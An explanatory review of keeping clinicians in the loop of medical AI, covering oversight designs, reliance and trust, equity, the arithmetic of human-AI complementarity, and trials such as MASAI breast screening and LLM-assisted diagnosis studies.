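# Keeping clinicians in the loop of medical AI: effects on diagnostic accuracy, physician trust and health equity

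## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and check prescriptions. Most require a clinician to review or approve the AI's output before it affects a patient. This arrangement is called having a human in the loop, a term from engineering.

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an ordinary case in which an endocrinologist performing a thyroid ultrasound sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may undergo a biopsy and further care they do not need. To reject it, the endocrinologist must document the decision, justify skipping the biopsy and reassure the patient. If the tool turns out to be right after the endocrinologist rejects the flag, the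 patient's treatment starts late and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

How much the patient gains from the endocrinologist's review depends on how often the tool is right about nodules like this one, how often the endocrinologist is right about them, and whether the endocrinologist can tell when to defer to the tool. The example does not include this information.

### Why clinicians review the output

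Clinicians review AI output mainly to catch errors. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) explains why this might work. Radiologists tend to miss things because of tiredness, distraction or the limits of perception, while AI systems tend to fail on cases that are unlike their training data or that depend on context they lack. These errors overlap only partly, so each side could catch some of the other's. Researchers use the term "complementarity" when a clinician and AI together do better than either alone.

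One reason to keep a clinician in the loop is context. A tool that reads ultrasound images works from the image, while the endocrinologist can also ask about symptoms, family history and what the patient wants. Another reason is accountability. Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) points out that legal and professional standards still make the physician responsible for the decision, even where AI shaped it. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* reports that patients, too, often want a physician's oversight before they will trust the technology.

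The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* explains the term as a focus on technology that enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. When the AMA passed its first AI policy in 2018, its board member Jesse Ehrenfeld predicted that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could outperform either alone. Specialists in health computing call this belief the "fundamental theorem of informatics", though it is not a mathematical theorem. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues that recent AI systems contradict it.

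A clinician can also be in the loop without checking much. The Digital Medicine Society describes "human in the loop" as a position in a workflow, which does not guarantee real oversight. According to the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment*, a real check requires a clinician who knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. One legal expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on the physician alone to fielding a soccer team with only a goalkeeper.

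### Who judges first, and who can stop an error

*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) defines the human in the loop as someone who may confirm, refine or override the AI's recommendation at a decision point. Arrangements that fit this definition differ in who judges first and who can still stop a mistake.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI's advice is already on the screen when the clinician starts to think about the case. A radiologist, for example, opens a scan and finds suspicious areas marked, perhaps with a confidence score. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version for general diagnosis, called "AI as first opinion". It used a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read notes and write answers. In this vignette study, clinicians judged written cases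 instead of treating patients. They read the model's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, then wrote an analysis. Only the clinician can stop an AI error in this arrangement, and has to do so after reading the AI's answer. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

"AI as second opinion" reverses the order. In the same trial, other clinicians wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's. In both versions, the system then marked where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Going first gives the clinician a judgement independent of the AI's. Comparing the two can expose a mistake by either, but not one that both make. But an LLM that receives the clinician's answers along with the case may lean towards them, making its judgement less independent.

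In breast screening, the clinician's role depends on how the AI is combined with the radiologists' readings. Where two radiologists read every mammogram, a clinic can run the AI after both of them. If neither sees a reason to recall the woman but the AI flags the image, a third reader, called the arbitrator, decides. This adds a chance to catch a missed cancer without reducing human reading. Alternatively, the AI can replace the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first, so that a second person reads the mammogram only when the AI and the first radiologist disagree. This saves a great deal of reading, but no second person checks the mammogram if the first radiologist and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

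AI can also sort cases. In the milder form, it reorders the radiologist's worklist so that a scan with a possible brain haemorrhage or collapsed lung moves to the top. A radiologist still reads every scan, but a wrong ranking delays the reading, which can be serious with a haemorrhage. A stronger form is Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol's "case allocation model". As RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes it, AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the rest go to both. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* lists three ways to allocate cases: AI can rule out normal ones, or the clinic can assign them by risk or by complexity. If AI clears a scan as normal and nobody opens it, that patient has no clinician in the loop to catch a missed finding.

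Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, alerts or risk scores about a particular patient. Some of it stays in the background until it detects a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, AI Consult, which Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, runs on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Each time the clinician finishes typing in a key field of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medication, the model checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green is a tick that needs no action. Yellow is a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, though the decision remains the clinician's. The clinician acts first, and the AI then checks for mistakes. A mistake can go uncorrected if the AI returns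 green, if the clinician leaves a yellow bell unopened, or if the clinician proceeds despite a red alert.

Penda put much of its design effort into timing and alert thresholds. The team first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians also learn to ignore red alerts if there are too many, so Penda kept red for missing vital signs and relaxed it for gaps in the patient's history. In other systems, Olawade and colleagues note, clinicians' responses to alerts also go back into the software to refine later ones.

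The least supervised systems are autonomous, meaning their output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. Utah has been working towards this with prescription renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The software cannot issue new prescriptions or handle controlled drugs. Human review decreases in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician checks renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and licensed reviewers check those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that the first 250 are counted separately for each category of medication. A Doctronic co-founder told the magazine that reviewers would look at a random 10% of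 renewals after the early checks. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

The last stage was still a plan five months into the pilot, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors remained in the loop. Nevertheless, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's wider experiment had grown by October 2026 to include pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI.

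Checking a sample of renewals, rather than every one, is better suited to finding recurring faults than to preventing individual errors. With a 10% sample, a single wrong renewal has a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, and by then the patient may have taken the drug. But if one software fault produces 20 wrong renewals, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the reviewer recognises the error, sampling can protect later patients, but it does little for those already affected. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* accepts audits after the fact for administrative tasks and calls for stronger controls beforehand for diagnosis and treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents renewals as routine administrative work, but a renewal is also a decision to continue a treatment.

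The official use of "autonomous" is broader and includes software that keeps a physician in the loop. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set for US medical services, sorts AI into three classes, which the AMA's editorial panel revised in May 2026. Assistive software presents relevant data for a physician to interpret. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation, at one of three levels. At Level I, a physician must still implement or reject each recommendation, so a human is in the loop. At Level II, the action is pending and someone has a reasonable opportunity to cancel it. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes.

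### Sensitivity and specificity

Whether a clinician should accept a tool's flag depends on how reliable its flags are, which a single accuracy figure cannot measure. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test or reader correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test or reader correctly clears. In a hypothetical example, a tool like the endocrinologist's examines 1,000 nodules, of which 50 are cancers.

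| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the nodule | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| AI does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool's sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its specificity is 855 out of 950, also 90%. Yet only 45 of its 140 flags, about 32%, are correct, because benign nodules are so much more common than cancers that even a 10% false alarm rate produces 95 false flags. In a clinic where half of the 1,000 nodules were cancers, the same tool would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. Developers can also change the threshold for a flag. Lowering it raises sensitivity because the tool catches more cancers, but reduces specificity because it also flags more benign nodules.

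### Trust and reliance

An endocrinologist who accepts all 140 flags in the table sends 95 patients with benign nodules for further tests. Accepting wrong AI advice like this is over-reliance if the endocrinologist's own judgement was right, or would have been without the flag. Over-reliance also occurs when the tool fails to flag one of the 5 remaining cancers and the clinician drops a justified suspicion as a result. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in favour of one's own wrong judgement.

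Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Under-reliance often comes from algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when one knows it to be more accurate. There are other causes too. The endocrinologist might over-rely on the tool without believing it, ordering the biopsy despite being sure that the nodule is a cyst, because overriding the tool means more paperwork and a risk of liability.

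Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so it helps to distinguish them. The AMA surveys physicians on whether AI improves their ability to care for patients, and their answers are evidence about trust. Researchers can study reliance by observing whether physicians change a diagnosis after seeing the AI's. A doctor may express strong doubts about AI in a survey but still accept every recommendation without review at the end of a long shift.

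A clinician needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the AI's reliability on the case at hand. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes it as neither dismissing the AI by reflex nor accepting its output blindly. Matching trust to the AI's average reliability is not enough. An endocrinologist who accepted a random third of the 140 flags would match the tool's overall record but still dismiss about 30 of the 45 cancers.

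Over-reliance is hard to measure when the AI goes first, because nobody knows what the clinician would have decided alone. Researchers then need either a comparison group without AI or a design in which the clinician answers first. Deskilling, in which clinicians lose their own ability at a task by relying on AI, makes over-reliance even harder to measure. Once clinicians can no longer spot an AI's error unaided, accepting it no longer counts as over-reliance by the definition above, even though the patient is no better off.

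### Three meanings of equity

Health equity is the absence of avoidable differences between groups in access to care, quality of care and health results. People discussing medical AI may use the term for any of these. Some mean equal accuracy, and measure the performance gap, which is the difference in an AI's or a team's accuracy between two groups of patients. Others mean access. Stanford Law School's account of the case for Utah's renewals, for example, starts with a shortage of providers and costs that keep patients from renewing. A third meaning is equal health results, which equal accuracy doesn't guarantee, because a correct diagnosis helps only patients who then get treatment. In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues measured quality of care and results separately. Independent physicians rated clinical errors, and patients reported in follow-up calls whether they felt better.

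One of the three can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a city and a rural district each have 100 people whose diabetes is damaging their eyes. Specialists screen 80 of them in the city and 20 in the district, and detect the damage in 90% of those they screen, or 72 people in the city and 18 in the district. The district then replaces its visiting specialist with an AI camera in every clinic. Screening there rises to 80 people, but the AI was trained mostly on images of city patients and detects the damage in only 75% of those screened in the district, or 60 people. Access is now equal, but the detection rate is 15 points lower in the district than in the city. If the district's hospital can treat only 18 people a year, just as many rural patients lose their sight as before. If the health service then requires a specialist to confirm every rural result, detection might rise above 75%,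 but the number of people screened might fall below 80 if specialists are scarce.

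## When does a clinician with AI diagnose better than either alone?

Whether a clinician with AI diagnoses better than either alone depends on how they settle their disagreements. Suppose each judges whether the same 1,000 patients have a certain disease, and the AI is correct for 900 patients and the clinician for 800. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician is equally accurate on the patients the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Then both are correct for 720 patients (90% of the clinician's 800), only the AI for 180, only the clinician for 80, and neither for 20.

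With just two possible answers, the clinician and the AI agree about 740 patients, including the 20 they both get wrong. They disagree about the other 260, and one of them is always right. Let p be the share of the 180 in which the clinician accepts the AI's correct advice, and q the share of the 80 in which the clinician keeps a correct view against wrong advice. A low p means under-reliance, and a low q means over-reliance. The number of correct diagnoses the team makes is:

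720 + 180p + 80q

To beat the AI's 900, the team needs:

80q > 180(1 − p)

The left side counts the AI errors that the clinician corrects. The right side counts the correct AI answers that the clinician overrules.

A clinician with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 corrects 40 AI errors and overrules 36 correct answers, so the team gets 904 right, slightly more than the AI alone. A clinician with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8 corrects 64 AI errors but overrules 72 correct answers, so the team gets 892 right. The second team does worse despite correcting more errors because the AI is right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements, and the more sceptical clinician overrules it too often. If p is below about 0.56, the team cannot match the AI even if the clinician never gives up a correct view.

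Improving on the clinician alone is much easier than improving on the AI alone. A clinician who settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin would get 850 right, 50 more than the clinician alone. But a clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad, and accepts a fixed share of it, will always score between the clinician's 800 and the AI's 900. To get more than 900 right, the clinician needs some ability to recognise in which disagreements the AI is wrong.

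These totals count all errors equally. If the 64 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 72 new ones were unnecessary follow-up scans, a hospital might reasonably prefer the team's 892 to the AI's 900. Studies often leave out this distinction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), found that overall accuracy was the main measure in 39 of the 73 diagnostic studies with a measurable outcome, and sensitivity in only 12.

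### When both make the same mistakes

Assuming that a clinician and an AI err independently is probably too optimistic, since some cases are hard for everyone. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) cite a 1986 experiment that ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. An LLM may also make the same errors as clinicians because it was trained on text that people wrote and may have picked up the habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

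The table below keeps the AI at 900 and the clinician at 800, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, and changes only the number of errors they share.

| Both wrong | Both right | Only AI right | Only clinician right | Team's score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent) | 720 | 180 | 80 | 904 | 980 |
| 40 | 740 | 160 | 60 | 898 | 960 |
| 100 | 800 | 100 | 0 | 880 | 900 |

Doubling the shared errors from 20 to 40 makes the team less accurate than the AI alone. In the bottom row, the clinician also gets wrong every case that the AI gets wrong, so the clinician can't correct any of the AI's errors, and whenever the two disagree, the clinician may overrule a right answer.

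Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting an LLM. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases without seeing the model's diagnoses, the model would diagnose the same cases, and evaluators would sort the results into the four groups used above. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs in 8.0%, only the model errs in 6.0%, and both err in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), so the 1.5% in the audit is 2.1 times the rate expected by chance.

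They suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with the clinician as it would if their errors were independent. Few hospitals could apply such a strict limit. They calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000, because shared errors are too rare to count precisely. To their knowledge, nobody had published the four-way count for unaided clinicians and an LLM on a hospital's own cases.

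In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 exam questions each. The physicians then saw the answer and sources of an AI system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the physician's first answer and the AI's answer were both right in 473 of the 736 decisions, only the AI's in 171, only the physician's in 48, and neither in 44. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions, so they were wrong together roughly 1.6 times as often as expected by chance.

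The same experiment measured p at 64.3% and q at 64.6%. Physicians kept 31 correct answers that the AI contradicted, but they also kept 61 wrong answers despite correct advice. They changed six answers that they and the AI had both got right. The AI's help raised the physicians' score by 12 percentage points, which was still 5 points below the 87.5% the AI would have scored alone.

AI and physician errors may overlap more on the hardest cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested five AI systems and eight physicians on 150 invented primary-care cases. All five systems missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and every physician who saw the case also missed it in seven of those eight. Physicians missed 43% of diagnoses overall, so if their errors were independent of the AI systems' errors, we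 would expect at most three or four such cases. Eight invented cases are weak evidence, but a second opinion would be most valuable in cases like these.

Some evidence also suggests that physicians make useful partners for AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and LLMs on 2,133 written cases. Physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. On this evidence, a hospital that wants to check an LLM's answers would get more new information from a physician than from a second LLM.

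### Experiments in medicine and other fields

The largest body of evidence on complementarity comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two combined performed. Because the experiments used different scales, the analysis converted each result to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

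The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64, but on average they fell short of whichever partner was better alone by 0.23. The second result depended on which partner was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People classifying bird images were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and the two together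 69%.

If errors were independent, the arithmetic above suggests that people correctly settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI when classifying birds, but only about 60% when judging reviews. Always siding with the AI would have correctly settled 69% of the disagreements about reviews.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This second comparison rests on just 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though those studies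 may have differed in other ways too. Results also vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular use in a clinic.

Medical research has the same gap. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis in the review by Strong and colleagues, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of these also reported how the AI did alone. About 86% of all 140 studies in the review reported positive results, but "positive" usually meant better than clinicians without AI. The review also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies that addressed complementarity directly. That analysis found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that full complementarity was uncommon and the effect varied with clinicians' expertise and how they worked with the AI.

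### Physicians with large language models

An early trial found a clear gap in diagnostic performance between a model and the physicians using it. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians in late 2023 to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

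Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92% in three runs on the same six cases. The researchers had refined its prompt in advance, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts and most had little experience with chatbots. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have narrowed the gap.

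Later trials have mostly found more benefit from combining physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a follow-up on patient-care decisions, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who used AI as a first or second opinion did better than those using conventional resources, but did not outperform the AI alone.

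In a trial with a much newer model, GPT-5, physicians who saw the AI's suggestions diagnosed more accurately than physicians without AI, but still less accurately than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists in France. Those in the AI group answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answers. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for physicians without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

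Over-reliance explains almost none of this shortfall. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. But when physicians were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 errors, leaving 93 uncorrected and putting p at about 48%. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) were similarly hard to persuade. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors with AI help, though those errors include cases where the AI was also wrong.

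In pooled trials, physicians diagnosed slightly better on average with an LLM than without one. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations, and found a Hedges' g of 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with an LLM does about as well as a physician at the 58th percentile without one. The confidence interval, from 0.12 to 0.29, makes a true average of zero unlikely. Because the comparison is with physicians who had no LLM, it doesn't show whether a physician with an LLM diagnoses better than the LLM alone.

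Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, were far less certain after searching the literature up to almost the same date. They included only peer-reviewed studies in their main analyses and kept different kinds of outcome separate, which left two studies for each main diagnostic result. Physicians with an LLM made the correct diagnosis 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the LLM helped. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by 4.88 points, but the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, adding a physician did not consistently improve results.

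These two analyses are compatible. The evidence supports a modest average improvement across the settings researchers have tried, but a particular hospital can't use it to predict its own results.

Results can differ widely even within one specialty, as two rheumatology trials show. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases with or without Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. About a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

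Physicians using Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, against 35.0% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool alone also scored 33.3%. Physicians using it listed the correct diagnosis in their top three more often, 49.2% against 39.2%, but this difference could also be chance. They were much faster, averaging 94 seconds per case against 206. They were overconfident, giving their leading diagnoses an average probability of 57% when a third were correct. A tool that halves the time without reducing accuracy could still help a busy clinic, provided physicians don't save that time by skipping checks that matter in other cases.

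In the other trial, which also had Knitza among its researchers, medical students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the LLM alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, gave three cases to 68 students. Those with the LLM listed the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it and 71.6% for the LLM alone. The students with the LLM took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287.

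It is surprising that the students and the model did better together than either alone, since the students were so much weaker than the model. If their errors were independent of the model's, the students would have had to settle about 94% of disagreements correctly, well above the rate in any of the other studies. They may have had better advice than the 71.6% suggests, for example because they asked follow-up questions or checked the model's answers against their other resources. The 6-point lead could also partly reflect the researchers' choice of cases, since there were only three.

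### Why the results differ

One reason is the gap in skill between the clinician and the AI. A better AI makes the team more accurate but makes complementarity harder to achieve. If the AI in the opening example improves from 900 correct diagnoses to 980 while the clinician stays at 800, and their errors are independent, only the clinician is right in 16 cases and only the AI is right in 196. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the team now gets about 949 cases right, which is 45 more than before but 31 fewer than the AI alone. Even a clinician who corrected the AI in all 16 cases would have to accept its advice in about 92% of the 196 for the team to match the AI alone.

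Results from older models therefore go out of date in two ways. First, the finding that GPT-4 barely helped physicians in 2023 is weak evidence of how much a stronger model would help them now, and the nephrology trial suggests that the benefit can be large. Second, an experiment in which people improved on a weak AI's performance gives little reason to expect them to improve on a strong one's.

The benefit of AI support also depends on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials in which AI support increased detection in breast screening and colonoscopy, and contrasts them with the lack of benefit in open-ended diagnosis. One plausible explanation is that the AI's output is easier to check in detection tasks. When software marks a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at it and decide whether it is a polyp. An unexpected diagnosis on a list is harder to check,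 particularly for a doctor who has never seen the disease.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Sánchez relied on the GPT-4 trial alone for open-ended diagnosis, and the nephrology trial found a clear benefit on open-ended cases. AI also does not always help clinicians read images. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but the radiologists did not improve on average with its help because they gave its output too little weight. They did best with the AI when they were unsure and the AI's confidence was high.

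Some of the variation comes from what the comparison group could use. Physicians without AI could consult their usual resources in the GPT-4 and Prof. Valmed trials, and neither trial found a clear gain in accuracy. The comparison groups had no such resources in the nephrology trial or in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), where 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. These physicians listed the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without any aid. Any good reference source might have produced part of that gain. But students with AI in the Marburg trial and physicians with AI in Everett and colleagues' trial did outperform groups with conventional resources.

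Comparing the same physicians before and after they see the AI's answer can exaggerate its benefit further. In the Prof. Valmed trial, the AI group's accuracy rose from 22% to 33% once they used the tool, but the comparison group reached 35% by other means. In the nephrology trial, the before-and-after gain was 32 points, while the advantage over the comparison group was 20. In the dermatology study, every physician answered first without help and then with the AI, so there is no separate comparison group to correct for this.

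Most of these experiments use written vignettes, and it isn't clear whether these favor the AI or the clinician. The AI benefits because a clinician has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not support using an LLM for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. With a real patient, the physician may notice something that never reaches the record, which would add cases that only the physician gets right and make complementarity more likely. But interruptions and full waiting rooms may leave physicians less time to weigh the AI's advice than they had in an experiment.

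The size of the benefit also depends on which cases researchers choose. They tend to pick difficult ones, because easy ones, which everyone gets right, can't show a difference between groups. If difficult cases make up one in ten of a clinic's patients and AI makes no difference to the rest, a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy on the difficult cases raises the clinic's overall accuracy by 2 points.

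## What happens to patients when clinicians use AI in practice?

Experiments with written cases can show whether a clinician reaches the right diagnosis, but not whether a patient's health improves as a result. Two large randomised trials have followed real patients, one in breast screening in Sweden and the other in primary care in Kenya, with clinicians making the final decisions in both. In Sweden, AI helped radiologists find more cancers while doing much less scan reading. In Kenya, independent reviewers rated decisions more highly when clinicians had AI, but the trial found no clear difference in how patients fared.

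### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, as in most European programmes. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second radiologist's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

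*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported version worked. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks. The program also flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

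At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the AI determined which ones got a second reader. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a reading session to decide which group's mammograms to read. This makes it unlikely that one group had better readers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines them with the earlier results on detection and workload.

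| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 76 more cancers. They also recalled 83 more women, but the number recalled unnecessarily was almost the same in both groups.

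The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were already present on the mammogram, but the readers missed them. Others are new and more aggressive (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026). If dropping the second reader had led radiologists to miss dangerous cancers more often, the interval cancer rate should have risen.

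MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

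The trial does not prove the 12% reduction because the same interval, which runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, includes no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

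ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the 12% reduction as an established effect, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls it nonsignificant. The proven result may still be enough for a health service short of radiologists, which mainly needs to know that it can save the reading time without missing many more cancers.

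The difference in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but it also needs careful interpretation. The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without, and the sensitivity figures are calculated from these totals. Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers. So unless chance explains much of the gap, the double-reading group contained dozens of cancers that nobody had found when the follow-up ended.

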